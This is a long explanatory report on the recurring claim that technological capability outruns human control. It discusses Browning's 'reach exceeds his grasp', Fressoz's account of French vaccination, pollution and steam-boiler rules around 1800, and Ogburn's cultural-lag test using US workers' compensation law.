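# "Man's reach exceeds his grasp": the recurring worry that technology outruns human control

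## What the claim says and where the phrase comes from

Since about 1800, scientists, politicians and critics have argued that technological capability grows faster than the human ability to control it or use it well. They have made this argument about steam boilers, vaccination, nuclear weapons, leaded petrol and in vitro fertilisation, and since 1960 about artificial intelligence. The argument has no settled name, so this report calls it "the outpacing claim", though people who make it often mean quite different things. The stock phrase for it is "man's reach exceeds his grasp", which is a misquotation.

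### Browning's line

Browning, in *Andrea del Sarto* (1855), gave the original to a painter. Andrea (1486–1531) was a Florentine whose frescoes earned him the title of the faultless painter. In the poem Andrea sits at a window on an autumn evening and talks to his wife, Lucrezia, who would rather be with the "Cousin" waiting for her outside. Andrea tells her that he can draw whatever he wants, easily and without preliminary sketches. Other painters in the city struggle all their lives to do half as much. Yet he thinks they are the better artists, because they are after something that he has never tried for:

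> Ah, but a man's reach should exceed his grasp,
> Or what's a heaven for?

Reach here means what a painter attempts, and grasp means what he can achieve. Andrea achieves everything he attempts, and he takes this as proof that he attempts too little. He calls his work "Placid and perfect", and "the worse" for it. Later he uses chalk to correct a badly drawn arm in a copy of a Raphael. He then rubs the correction out, because the picture has a soul that his own faultless drawing lacks.

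So "should exceed" is praise of aspiration, spoken by someone who has failed to live up to it. Scherle (2022), in *Andrea del Sarto by Robert Browning*, points out the irony of Andrea's self-awareness, and the plot supports this reading, since he ends the evening by agreeing to paint more pictures to cover the Cousin's debts. Little of that irony survived in general use. A reviewer in the Washington Free Beacon observed that the public remembered the couplet but not the rest of the poem. Dictionary.com glosses the line simply as advice to attempt even what may prove impossible, and McLuhan (1964), in *Understanding Media*, kept the approving sense in a pun: a man's reach "must exceed his grasp or what's a metaphor?"

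People who use the phrase to warn about technology drop Browning's "should", which turns advice into a description. They also change the meaning of "reach" and "grasp". Browning's man tries to do something and cannot, whereas the warning is about people who succeed and then cannot manage the consequences. Christopher Nolan's film *The Prestige* (2006) illustrates the difference. Smith (2018) points out in *The fatality of scientific monomania* that the film's Nikola Tesla calls the saying false while he builds a machine about which he has serious misgivings. Tesla is right in Browning's sense, because the machine works. But it makes living copies of a stage magician, who then drowns one at every performance.

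Versions of the worry are much older than the phrase. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates describes the god Theuth presenting his inventions to Thamus, king of Egypt, and promising that writing will improve the Egyptians' memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that the ability to invent an art is different from the ability to judge its harm to users. In Benjamin Jowett's milder translation, the inventor is "not always the best judge". Thamus predicts that writing will make people forgetful and let them seem wise without being so. In *Technopoly*, Postman (1992) agreed with Thamus on both counts but faulted him for not imagining writing's benefits. The independent judge in the story therefore misjudges too, which weakens the case for solving the problem by taking the decision away from inventors.

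### Versions of the claim, and a rival

Winston Churchill's essay *Fifty Years Hence* (1931) states the modern claim about as strongly as anyone has, but it mixes at least three versions of it. These should be assessed separately, because evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The first version, the foresight gap, is that people cannot predict what a technology will do until it is in wide use. Churchill, for example, argued that one can forecast the inventions of the next fifty years with some assurance but can only guess at how they will affect people's habits and outlook. A columnist in MIT Technology Review went further in a reply to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who wanted society to forgo certain technologies in advance. The columnist wrote that radar began as a weapon of war and became a foundation of air travel, and that across thousands of innovations "the early assessment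 is unrelated to the outcome".

To support that, someone would have to collect forecasts made before a technology spread, including the dull ones that came true, and check them against events. Two striking surprises are not enough. Evidence against a foresight gap would be a record of people naming the eventual harm beforehand and giving the right reasons. Even then, a single correct warning proves less than it seems to, because with enough guesses one will be right by luck. A careful person at the time must also have been able to tell the good warning from the bad ones. The columnist also argued that hindsight doesn't help, because people still cannot say whether cars have been good for society on balance. But that is a problem of weighing known effects against each other, and someone who cannot do that could still have predicted traffic deaths.

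The moral gap version of the claim is that human character or ethics has not improved in step with technical power. Churchill wrote that while knowledge and power grow at "measureless speed", men's "virtues and their wisdom have not shown any notable improvement". *Our Ethics Must Catch Up with Our Increasingly Powerful Technology*, in Scientific American, compares humanity to a 16-year-old with a new licence and a 500-horsepower Ferrari. Disasters alone cannot support this version, because ignorance or weak laws would produce the same disasters. The evidence would have to show whether people who understood what they were doing, and were free to do otherwise, treated others any better than their predecessors did with less powerful tools. A long improvement in such conduct would count against the moral gap, and so would repeated cases of people holding a dangerous power and declining to use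 it. Churchill's argument also has a logical flaw. If character stays constant while power grows, the distance between them increases, but it does not follow that the character was ever inadequate to the power.

A third version, the institutional gap, is that laws, customs and organisations adjust too slowly. Churchill's example was that the parliaments of every country had already proved "quite inadequate" to the economic problems of 1931. This is the most testable version, since laws and inventions have dates, and the American sociologist William Ogburn tried to measure the delay between them, which he called cultural lag. But Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that when a technology changes faster than a society can assess the change and respond, this does not show that safeguards are failing or falling behind. Existing rules may already cover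 the new technology, or people may hold it back until new rules are ready. A supporter of the institutional gap therefore has to show that harm occurred during the delay and that an earlier rule would have prevented it. An opponent can show that older law, such as ordinary liability for damage, already dealt with the problem.

The German philosopher Günther Anders described a "Promethean gap" between what people can produce and what they can imagine or feel about its effects. An official may know to the nearest thousand how many people a bomb would kill and feel nothing in proportion to that number. The official has predicted the effects correctly, so the foresight gap doesn't explain the failure, and the official need not be a bad person. This version of the claim would gain support if people who had the figures decided as though they did not, and if making the effects vivid to them changed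 their decisions. If vivid knowledge changed no one's choices, the failure would have to have another cause.

All four versions attribute the problem to some human shortcoming. The rival power explanation is that the dangers are known and controllable, but those who could act gain from not acting. Postman gives the example of entrepreneurs who encourage hope in a new technology because they know it is "economically unwise to reveal the price". He held this view only in part. He insisted that a technology has winners and losers, but also that the winners often share the general enthusiasm, so there need not be a plot.

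The power explanation gains support when a remedy was available, an identifiable party resisted it because of the cost, and private papers show that a firm or ministry knew of the danger before the public did. If control came quickly once the financial incentives reversed, the ability to control was probably there before. The explanation would fail in a case where no remedy existed, or where people with nothing to gain from the danger made the same mistake as everybody else. It is easy to confuse with the moral gap, since concealing a danger for profit is also bad behavior. A more scrupulous successor should do better if the problem was the character of the person in charge, but will soon act much the same if the problem was the incentives of the job.

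More than one of these accounts can be true of a single case, and it is usually useful to find out which explains most of the damage. *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) asks which warnings societies validate and which they ignore or subordinate to other priorities. Where the record shows an ignored warning, the foresight gap is a weaker explanation, and the question becomes why nobody with authority listened.

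### Capability minus control

The common core of the four versions is a comparison of two rates, and a little notation makes it easier to see what the comparison can establish. Sienicki and Sienicki devised theirs for artificial intelligence, but it fits any technology. Let C(t) be the capability of a technology at time t, so far as it has serious consequences, and K(t) the combined capacity of people and institutions to understand, monitor, restrain and interrupt it. The gap is

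G(t) = C(t) − K(t).

G changes at the rate dG/dt = dC/dt − dK/dt. Capability is outpacing control when dC/dt is larger than dK/dt, which means that G is rising. Whether anyone is in danger depends instead on the level of G.

Two invented towns have steam boilers. Every boiler needs one inspection a year and is unsafe without it. For each town, C is the number of inspections the boilers require, and K is the number the inspectors can carry out.

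| Town | Year | C (inspections needed) | K (inspections possible) | G = C − K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ashby | 1 | 100 | 200 | −100 |
| Ashby | 10 | 160 | 220 | −60 |
| Barlow | 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Barlow | 10 | 300 | 280 | 20 |

In Ashby, capability has outpaced control. The town added 60 boilers and only 20 inspections, so G rose by 40. But G is still negative, so the town has spare capacity and inspectors reach every boiler. In Barlow, boilers and inspections grew by the same amount, so control did not fall behind, but 20 boilers went without an inspection in both years. If Barlow hired enough inspectors to bring G down to 10, the gap would be narrowing, but the town would still be unsafe because 10 boilers would go without an inspection.

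The trend in Ashby still matters. At the same pace, the town would use up its spare capacity between thirteen and fourteen years later, and a sensible council would want to know that in advance. The outpacing claim is most useful as this kind of forecast, but making one requires a starting level as well as a direction.

It also needs a common unit. The table works because both columns count inspections. Suppose the council had instead recorded total engine power, which rose from 1,000 to 1,500 horsepower, and the number of inspectors, which rose from 10 to 16. Subtracting the second from the first, G rises from 990 to 1,484, which suggests that capability is outgrowing control. If the same power is recorded in thousands of horsepower, C rises from 1 to 1.5 and G falls from −9 to −14.5, which suggests the opposite, though only the unit has changed. Percentage growth doesn't depend on the unit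 (power grew by 50 per cent and inspectors by 60), but it can't show whether 16 inspectors are enough. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same objection to putting two unrelated indices on a scale from 0 to 1. Capability has to be measured as the demand it places on a particular safeguard, and control as the ability to meet that demand.

They would also keep a separate tally for each danger, because an overall surplus can hide a shortfall in one area. Ashby's 60 spare inspections don't help people living next to a chemical works if the inspectors know only boilers.

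In most statements of the outpacing claim, only technological power can be measured. Churchill could calculate that the hydrogen in a pound of water, turned into helium, would run a thousand-horsepower engine for a year, but he had no such measure of mercy. Similarly, the teenager's maturity can't be rated the way the Ferrari's horsepower can. The moral gap may still be real, but comparing growth rates cannot establish it. Anyone defending it has to argue from particular cases in which people had a certain power and either had or lacked the restraint it required.

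### Technological determinism

Technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society can only adjust to it, often accompanies the outpacing claim. In the notation above, a determinist takes the path of C(t) as given and thinks people can alter only K(t).

The view has two halves, and some writers accept only one. Postman thought that once a culture admits a technology, the technology "plays out its hand" whatever its users intend, but he allowed that a culture might refuse to admit it. Churchill wavered on this point. He wrote that mankind was "moving too fast to stop" because millions of people now depended on modern processes for their lives, but a few pages later he thought it would be much better to call a halt than "to be mastered by our own apparatus".

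The outpacing claim does not require determinism. Someone can believe that capability is growing faster than control because governments and firms chose to fund one and not the other, and that they could choose differently. But people easily move from "faster" to "unstoppable", and critics think this does harm. Sally Wyatt, a scholar of technology quoted in STS Infrastructures (2019), objects that determinism "leaves no space for human choice" and absolves people of responsibility for what they make and use. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised determinism's antidemocratic slant, and focuses more on how citizens come to believe that a given technology is unavoidable. In a remark reprinted in Technology and Society, Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen say that technology may not drive history, but "the fact that influential people believe that it ...". For example, a minister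 who is sure that nothing can slow a technology will not try to slow it, and its arrival will then seem to confirm the minister's belief.

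## Steam engines, chemical works and vaccination around 1800

In a popular historical version of the foresight gap, industrial societies built first and noticed the damage much later. The best-known account is the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's 1986 book on what he called the "risk society". Beck argued that earlier dangers had mostly come from nature, stayed local, or looked like minor side effects of progress. The new ones, he said, came from industry itself and could spread across the world, and people had only recently begun to question the kind of development that produced them. He called this self-questioning "reflexive" modernity.

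In *Happy Apocalypse* (2024; first published in French in 2012), the historian of science Jean-Baptiste Fressoz tries to refute this story. He studied disputes over factories, machines and vaccines in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century France and Britain, and found that people had seriously considered the dangers, "sometimes with dread", before they went ahead. If he is right, ignorance explains little of the harm in these cases, and the power explanation looks stronger.

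Fressoz calls what happened instead disinhibition, meaning the ways people make a known danger acceptable so that a technology can proceed. *Modernity and the Climate Crisis*, an excerpt from the book, divides it into two phases, "contemplating danger and normalising it". His episodes tend to follow the same order. Neighbours, doctors or workers object to a new technique on specific grounds, and their objections threaten an investment or a policy that the state cares about. Officials then turn to experts, who either find the technique harmless or write a rule for making it safe. Anyone who follows the rule now has the law on their side. People can still complain that an owner has broken the rule, or ask for compensation, but they have lost the argument about whether the technique should be used there at all.

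Fressoz claims that safety rules, consultations and health surveys generally served to legitimise what somebody had already done. This doesn't require anyone to have been ignorant of the danger, and the rules may well have reduced it.

### Smallpox

Before vaccination, doctors protected people against smallpox by inoculation. They cut the skin and put in pus from a smallpox patient, hoping to cause a mild case that would leave the person immune. It usually worked, but it killed some patients, and inoculated people could infect others while they were ill. In Boston in 1721, 6 of 286 inoculated people died, about 1 in 48, a much smaller share than among those who caught the disease naturally. In the 1750s the mathematician Charles Marie de La Condamine presented the same kind of comparison to the French public. He said that choosing the smaller risk was a problem of arithmetic and should not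 be turned into one of conscience.

Fressoz reports in *Comment sommes-nous devenus modernes* that after La Condamine had campaigned for inoculation for four years, fewer than a hundred people in Paris had been inoculated. The objectors understood the figures. In 1763 a pamphleteer named Le Hoc pointed out that an inoculated person exposed neighbours to smallpox without their consent, and the regional high courts banned inoculation inside cities for that reason.

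The mathematician Jean d'Alembert explained why people might refuse inoculation even if it greatly raised the average lifespan. He imagined that smallpox was the only fatal disease, that it killed equal numbers at every age, and that anyone who escapes it lived to exactly 100. The average lifespan would then be 50 years. If inoculating every infant killed one in five and made the rest safe, the average would rise to 0.8 × 100 = 80 years. The state would gain 30 years per citizen, but d'Alembert doubted that any citizen would be brave or rash enough to take a one-in-five chance of dying at once. He concluded that no state could require it.

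Wealthy families also gathered their own information, keeping hour-by-hour journals of inoculations and passing them around. Rival inoculators published reports of each other's accidents. When the duchesse de Boufflers caught smallpox in 1765 despite her inoculation, Paris society talked about it for a month. The Paris medical faculty used such accounts as evidence in its own inquiry.

Vaccination, which Edward Jenner announced in 1798 and French doctors took up in 1800, used matter from cowpox, a much milder disease, instead of smallpox pus. It was far safer, but the immunity wore off. Vaccinators also worked from arm to arm, taking fluid from one child's blister to vaccinate the next, which could pass on syphilis. Inoculators had recognised that risk in the 1760s.

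Napoleon's government wanted to eradicate smallpox, but Napoleon refused to make vaccination compulsory (Fressoz 2018). A vaccine committee therefore had to persuade people, and it told them that the vaccine carried no risk and protected for life. Chappon was among those who objected in print, replying to the committee's report in *Traité historique des dangers de la vaccine*. In Britain, the physician William Rowley published a picture of a boy whose face had supposedly turned into that of an ox (Eisen 2021, *The Mark of the Beast*).

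The committee maintained its claim for about six decades. Fressoz describes how vaccinators filled in tables, with the number of vaccinations in a column of figures and any ulcers, swellings and rashes in a column headed "observations". Officials at the next level were compiling totals, so they copied the figures and dropped most of the remarks. The central committee's reports described the frequency of complications with adverbs, from "very rarely" to "very often", instead of numbers. Local government paid vaccinators by the number of people they treated, and a medical jury could bar anyone who publicised accidents from practising. If a vaccinated person caught smallpox, the committee's doctors could decide that the vaccine had been a "false" one, or that the illness was a different disease called varioloid. Newspapers, including medical ones, needed the committee's approval to print anything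 on the subject.

Fressoz writes that ignorance had to be "produced in a calculated way". The press controls were certainly deliberate, but the loss of the remarks column may not have been, since offices that compile totals tend to leave out information that can't be counted.

Syphilis is his best evidence. An Italian medical journal described an outbreak from contaminated vaccine in 1824, but the French committee revised its position only in the 1860s, after scandals involving hundreds of infected children. Vaccinators then began to grow the vaccine on cows. Later in the century, the physician Alfred Fournier still complained in *Leçons sur la syphilis vaccinale* of colleagues who vaccinated without thinking about where their material came from. He had just seen two families infected, with one death. A careful reader in 1805 could have distinguished the warning about syphilis from Rowley's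 report of an ox-faced boy, because doctors already knew that inserting infected matter could transmit syphilis.

Vaccination also saved lives. Vaccinators had treated nearly 500,000 people in France by 1803. According to the University of Lausanne's *Vaccinating the Nation* (2022), they reached about half of French children within ten years, and life expectancy rose from 30 years in 1800 to 37 in 1810. Those figures don't separate vaccination from other causes, but Fressoz himself credits inoculation and vaccination with a good part of Europe's population growth. Overriding the objectors almost certainly did much more good than harm here, so showing that disinhibition helped a technology spread is not a criticism of the technology.

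It is harder to say whether the false promise of perfection was necessary. Honest statistics had failed to persuade people to accept inoculation, but inoculation was much more dangerous than vaccination. *Le clergé et la diffusion de la vaccination* (Bercé, 1983) quotes contemporaries astonished at a "vaccinal frenzy", which suggests that many people would have been vaccinated without the promise. The promise also led to deaths, because the committee could not recommend revaccination while it insisted on lifelong immunity. Revaccination became general only from the 1840s.

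### Factory pollution and the decree of 1810

Jean-Antoine Chaptal, one of the interior ministers who controlled what newspapers printed about the vaccine, was also one of the largest chemical manufacturers in France. France had about a dozen sulphuric acid works in 1789, and entrepreneurs opened more than forty during the Revolution and under Napoleon, often inside cities. From 1809 dozens of new factories made artificial soda by a process that gave off a ton of hydrochloric acid vapour for every two tons of soda. The vapour corroded everything nearby, and townspeople, mayors and farmers sent the authorities a stream of petitions.

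Before the Revolution the city police would have been a strong ally for them, because the police, like most doctors of the time, believed that bad air caused disease. The police fined polluters and could order a workshop out of town or have it demolished. Manufacturers with expensive plant found this intolerable. In an official report of 1804, Chaptal and a fellow chemist, Guyton de Morveau, asked how anyone could invest while a mere police magistrate could ruin him. In October 1809 the interior minister asked the Institut de France, the national academy, for advice on the soda works, and it reported within the month.

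The decree of 15 October 1810 sorted factories into three classes. The worst, such as soda works, had to stand away from houses and needed approval at the highest level after an inquiry in every commune within five kilometres. Less harmful ones could stay near houses with a local official's approval. Once a factory had its permit, the criminal law on unhealthy fumes no longer applied to it, and neighbours could no longer hope to have it closed, though they could still sue for damages in the civil courts.

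Historians other than Fressoz read the decree in much the same way. Jarrige (2011), reviewing Geneviève Massard-Guilbaud's history of industrial pollution, describes a shift from safeguarding public health to protecting industry. Massard-Guilbaud, in *Dos siglos de gestión del Estado Francés de la contaminación industrial*, says that the reform was meant for industrial property. An essay in La Vie des idées (2010), a French online review, concludes from the decree that the usual story of a late awakening to pollution is mistaken. *French regulations and the Seveso Directive*, in the engineers' reference work Techniques de l'Ingénieur, suggests instead that the decree was a response to the 1794 explosion of the Grenelle gunpowder factory, which killed more than 1,000 people. The explosion came sixteen years before the decree, and the soda petitions fit the decree's date and contents much better.

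Compensation put some pressure on polluters. Around Marseille in the 1820s, residents and local councils wanted the soda works closed, but the government kept them open. So many residents then sued that by 1823 the damages threatened to bankrupt the manufacturers. When the manufacturers complained to the government, an advisory board at the interior ministry replied that the suits should continue, because heavy damages would force the owners to find a way to condense the vapour. This argument is reasonable, but a firm will clean up only if that costs less than paying damages. In the 1850s, a Marseille gas company chose to pay for the wells it had polluted rather than seal its tar tanks.

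Experts addressed the remaining worry about health. Two members of the Paris health council, Alexandre Parent-Duchâtelet and Jean-Pierre Darcet, wrote in 1829 that it took more facts to prove a factory harmless than to prove it a nuisance, and that collecting them was the best service they could do for the city's manufacturers. Darcet was a soda manufacturer himself. A year later the physician Louis-René Villermé showed that death rates in the districts of Paris followed residents' incomes, not the narrowness of the streets or the presence of workshops. Officials could conclude that industry would make people healthier by making them richer. Villermé's finding about poverty was real, but a comparison of whole districts cannot show that acid vapour is harmless to the people next door. The danger of white lead was clearer. Parisian hospitals regularly warned about it, but according to a review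 in La Vie des idées, the health council's doctors avoided the question and stressed the needs of French industry.

The decree of 1810 fits Fressoz's sequence closely. The dangers were public knowledge, the people who shaped the decree had money in the industry, and it took away the neighbours' most effective remedy. But it also kept the dirtiest works away from houses and left owners open to ruinous lawsuits. The journalist Preston Gralla, in a *Book Review* of *Happy Apocalypse*, takes the argument to be that regulation gave industrialists "essentially a free pass", which is too strong for this decree.

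### Gasometers and steam boilers

In 1822 the engineer Antoine Pauwels built a gasometer, a tank for storing lighting gas, in the middle of Paris. It was the largest in the world, ten times the size of those in London, and an English engineer told the House of Commons that it "must be virtually ungovernable". Wealthy neighbours campaigned against it in the press, with support from several members of the Academy of Sciences. But Pauwels had his permit and had spent the money, and the government would have owed him substantial compensation for dismantling the tank. The government instead asked the Academy for safety rules, which required monitoring devices, rods to stop the tank from swaying, and materials that would not burn.

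Fressoz's World Bank background paper, *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, argues that the rules made gasometers safer but also did lasting damage. Because the rules were national, anyone who complied could put a gasometer, even an oversized one, in any French city. An earlier article of his, *The emergence of the technical safety standard in France, c. 1820*, says the rules were meant to limit industrial risk but also to legalise it.

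Steam boilers followed in 1823. The interior minister had heard about explosions in Britain and the United States and decided to ban high-pressure engines near homes, which in practice meant in cities. Industrialists and engineers protested that the engines were essential and saved coal. A commission that included the physicists Pierre-Simon Laplace and André-Marie Ampère then proposed a compromise. Each boiler would have a safety valve that workers could not reach, and two metal plates that would melt if the steam became too hot. A mining engineer would test and stamp the boiler before use and inspect it once a year. In 1828 the government added a formula for the thickness of the walls:

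t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d the diameter in centimetres and n the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across that worked at five atmospheres needed walls at least 10.2 millimetres thick (0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3). Fressoz knows of no earlier equation that defined the legal shape of an object.

France adopted its boiler rules when it had only about 200 steam engines, none of which had yet caused an accident. Because the law came early, this case fits poorly with the institutional gap. It also fits poorly with Fressoz's remark in *Happy Apocalypse* that people discuss a technology only after the first complaints or accidents have shown it to be a fait accompli. The remark describes the gasometer well, but the boiler rules, though a concession to industry, applied to thousands of machines that nobody had built yet.

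Britain, by contrast, did not regulate industrial boilers until 1902. Parliament rejected a bill on steamboat boilers in 1817 and later held several more inquiries. Thousands of boilers were already in use by 1817, so a new standard would have been hard to impose. Owners also argued that any standard would soon be obsolete, and that nobody had a better reason to prevent an explosion than a factory's owner. Dozens of boilers still exploded each year. To keep the government out, a group of Manchester industrialists founded an inspection association in 1854, but it attracted few members. Its chief engineer left in 1859 to start a very successful company that combined inspection with insurance. By the 1880s, insurers covered about half of Britain's roughly 100,000 boilers.

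The insurers' inspectors visited five times a year, looked inside the boiler on one of those visits, and tracked corrosion. French mining engineers visited once a year and looked only at the outside. Most of the insurers' effort went into inspection, as their charges show. The first company charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and 3 to insure it.

In the 1860s the two countries had about the same rate of explosions, some 6 a year for every 10,000 boilers. Among British boilers under insurers' inspection the rate was about 2. Fressoz also gives figures per 10,000 boilers for 1882–92:

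| Country | Explosions | People killed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

Judging by these numbers, the French standard did little to prevent explosions. After forty years under it, French boilers exploded about as often as British boilers, which had no standard. In 1865 the French government abolished the thickness formula and the yearly state inspection, and by the 1880s the French explosion rate had fallen. Regular maintenance seems to have mattered much more than thick walls. The evidence is imperfect because nobody counted British boilers properly, and careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance. Still, British boiler explosions killed 822 people between 1852 and 1879, and an earlier law could have saved many of them only if it had required the kind of inspection that insurers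 carried out.

Gas is a better case for standards. In London around 1820, companies stored gas in huge sacks and old beer barrels, although Britain was twenty years ahead of France in the technology and had cheaper iron. The first Paris gasworks, built under the Academy's rules, were of much better quality. London set up a board to supervise its gasworks in 1872, seven years after a gasometer explosion killed 12 people.

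French critics at the time noticed the legitimising effect that Fressoz describes. One complaint, in an engineering school's manual of 1830, was that an owner who complied with the boiler rules had legal protection, although most accidents came from poor maintenance. The industrial society of Mulhouse refused to apply the rules strictly, because locking up a safety valve made it impossible to check whether it was stuck. Enginemen objected to devices designed on the assumption that they were the main cause of accidents. One steamboat engineman said that captains had ordered him to do things he knew were dangerous, and that he should have had the right to refuse.

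### How far the argument extends

Evens (2025), reviewing *Happy Apocalypse* in *Technology and Culture*, praised its empirical depth but criticised its broad claims and limited geography. The boiler figures support the criticism about geography, since a history of risk based on the United States or Germany would be quite different. The United States had no standards for factory boilers, its leading boiler insurer attracted few customers, and its boilers exploded about four times as often as French or British ones. Germany did better than all three countries.

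They also raise a difficulty for disinhibition. If steam power needed safety rules to go ahead, it should have struggled in countries without them. Yet in the 1860s Britain had about 80,000 steam engines to France's 25,000. Fressoz could answer that British owners' appeals to property and self-interest served the same purpose as the French rules, since he defines disinhibition to include all sorts of ways of making a technology acceptable. But then almost any successful argument for a technology counts as disinhibition, and the term does little to explain why one country regulated and another did not. It is most useful where someone can show, as with the decree of 1810, which objection a rule defeated and who wanted it defeated.

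The sociologist Yannick Barthe, in *Aux risques du passé*, accepted that Fressoz had disproved the idea that people in the past loved progress. But he complained that Fressoz's book was vague about who did the disinhibiting, and he thought it ignored decades of sociological work on expertise and regulation. He argued that modernity has at least become *more* reflexive, because people today question everything about a technology, including the experts and the consultations. Beaurain (2012), in *Fressoz Jean-Baptiste, L'apocalypse joyeuse*, also regretted that the book never confronts the sociology of risk on its own conceptual terms.

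In a reply printed with Barthe's review, Fressoz named the actors in his account, including the vaccine committee, Chaptal and the Paris health council. He then asked what the new reflexivity had achieved, given the rush for shale gas and the repeated failure of climate summits. Both could be right, because Barthe's point was about the amount of criticism and Fressoz's was about its results. The petitions against the soda works show that some people did notice the problem in 1810. Finding out whether people notice more now would require comparing similar disputes from both periods, which neither Barthe nor Fressoz did.

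## Industrial accidents in the United States and Ogburn's test of cultural lag

Britain had no law on industrial boilers until 1902, but calling that a delay requires saying when the law was due. William Ogburn called such delays cultural lag and tried to settle questions of this kind with dates and statistics. In *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922), he argued that the parts of a culture change at different speeds, and that many social problems arise because laws and customs still fit conditions that no longer exist. He turned the institutional gap into a hypothesis and gave a procedure for testing it.

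Ogburn had earlier taught the economic interpretation of history, which traces what people do to their economic interests. In *Sociology and Scientism*, Bannister (1988) describes how the passions and propaganda of the First World War made Ogburn doubt that people were so rational. At first he thought, following Freud, that people disguised their economic motives. Later he decided that timing mattered more than disguise. In Bannister's example, Ogburn stopped seeing the belief that a woman's place is in the home as a cover for male economic privilege and came to see it as an old value that new technology had made obsolete. He had moved from something like the power explanation to the institutional gap, and his evidence on accidents is relevant to both.

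### Material culture, adaptive culture and lag

Ogburn used "material culture" to mean houses, factories, machines, raw materials, food and other physical things. People also need ways of using these things, from the technique of handling a tool to customs, laws and governments. He called the part of this non-material culture that people have fitted to their material conditions "adaptive culture". The rules for operating a machine are thoroughly adaptive, but the family is only partly so, because affection between its members has little to do with machinery.

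When material conditions change, the adaptive culture has to change too, and the lag is the time this takes. Ogburn called the lag a period of maladjustment. To show that one had occurred, he required evidence that the old rules fitted the new conditions worse than they had fitted the old conditions, and worse than new rules would.

Ogburn's diagram has one line for the material conditions and another for the adaptive culture, each solid before the change and dotted after it. Point *a* marks the change in material conditions, point *b* marks the adjustment, and the distance between them is the lag. Because both points are dates, the lag can be measured in years without a common unit for material conditions and culture, but the dates are hard to choose.

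Ogburn's first illustration was forestry. Early American settlers had more forest than they wanted, and in some places they killed and burned the trees and planted between the stumps. This policy of "exploitation" suited a small population that needed farmland. As the population and its industries grew, the forests shrank, but people kept cutting as before. Ogburn put *b* no earlier than 1904, when the first National Conservation Congress met. Before that there had been some scientific papers and a little teaching of forestry, but no large movement.

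Ogburn considered several dates for *a*. One was early in the nineteenth century, when the government could have set aside permanent forests as the country expanded. He settled on about 1875, when railways and industry were growing quickly and loggers had begun to clear the forests of the Great Lakes. He concluded that the lag was at least a quarter of a century.

Point *b* is the date of an actual event, but point *a* is Ogburn's judgment of "when we should have started the conservation movement". He also remarked that close observers in the 1870s foresaw the growth of population and industry but did not appreciate what it would mean for the forests. If he was right, the early part of the delay is better evidence for a foresight gap than for slow institutions, since legislators could hardly have acted on a danger that nobody had noticed.

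### Compensation for injured workers

Ogburn's main test of cultural lag was American law on workplace accidents. By one estimate he used, industrial accidents in 1913 killed around 25,000 people in the United States and disabled 700,000 for four weeks or longer. An estimate for 1917, an unusually busy year for industry, gave 28,000 deaths, about 875,000 long disabilities and 3 million shorter ones.

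For centuries, injured workers had sought compensation through the common law of negligence, under which courts made the person at fault pay. Ogburn thought this had worked tolerably well when tools were simple, accidents were few and masters knew their servants. It worked badly in machine industry, partly because employers had three strong defences. An employer owed nothing if the injury came from an ordinary risk of the job, because the worker had accepted that risk by taking the job ("assumption of risk"). The employer also owed nothing if the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the accident in any way ("contributory negligence"), or if another employee had caused it (the "fellow-servant rule").

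State legislatures weakened these defences slowly. Alabama passed the first act to do so in 1885, following a British law of 1880, and only six other states adopted the same model. Twenty states limited or abolished the fellow-servant rule for railways, mostly after 1900, and seven changed nothing.

Ogburn saw that these reforms could undermine his argument. If a reformed liability law had looked after injured workers, the country had already adjusted and there was little lag to measure. He therefore collected figures on what workers received:

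- In samples from New York and Pennsylvania, between a quarter and a third of the families of married men killed at work received nothing.
- Of 902 workers in New York with temporary disabilities, 397 received nothing and another 304 recovered less than half of their lost wages and expenses. Only 201, or 22 per cent, did better than that.
- In Illinois, only 53 per cent of the injured workers who received compensation had their money within two years.
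- Legal expenses consumed between 10 and 50 per cent of what the courts awarded.

Workmen's compensation removed the need to establish fault. Injured workers received a payment almost automatically, with the amount based on the injury, and industry bore part of the cost. Ogburn thought the American laws were clearly better than what came before, but imperfect. The payments were too low, many of the laws were optional for employers, and most covered perhaps three-quarters of employees at best.

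Ogburn could date these laws fairly precisely. Maryland passed a limited law in 1902 and Montana another in 1909, but both turned out to be unconstitutional, as did New York's general act of 1910. Five states had laws in force by the beginning of 1912, and 42 of the 48 had them by the end of 1921. Ogburn set *b* at 1915 because by the end of that year every highly industrialised state except Pennsylvania and Delaware had a law.

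Point *a* was harder, because nobody had counted early industrial accidents. Ogburn began with the growth of industry. Some of his figures, rounded, are:

| Year | Share of population in towns of 8,000 or more | Miles of railway | Coal mined (million long tons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1840 | 8.5% | 2,800 | 1.8 |
| 1850 | 12.5% | 9,000 | 6.3 |
| 1870 | 20.9% | 52,900 | 29.5 |
| 1910 | 38.8% | 250,000 | 447.9 |

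Industry grew throughout, with no sharp break to serve as *a*, so Ogburn estimated the number of accidents. About 3.5 million males worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade in 1870. From the 1913 data he derived a death rate of about 1 per 1,000 for such workers, which gives 3,500 deaths in 1870. In the 1917 figures, long disabilities were about 30 times as common as deaths, and short ones about 100 times as common. Those ratios give roughly 100,000 long disabilities and 350,000 short ones in 1870. For 1870 to 1910, he estimated 300,000 deaths, 9 million long disabilities and 30 million short ones.

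Ogburn admitted that nobody knew whether the 1913 accident rate also applied in 1870, but he thought that even half as many accidents would have justified a compensation law. He placed *a* between 1850 and 1870 and described the lag as about half a century. His dates give a range of 45 to 65 years.

### When was the law due?

The estimate of 3,500 deaths can't establish point *a*, because no particular number of deaths makes a compensation law necessary. Ogburn also assumed that the death rate stayed the same, so by his figures there were more workers in 1913 than in 1870, but each was in no more danger. A family that lost its earner in 1840 needed money as badly as one that lost its earner in 1870.

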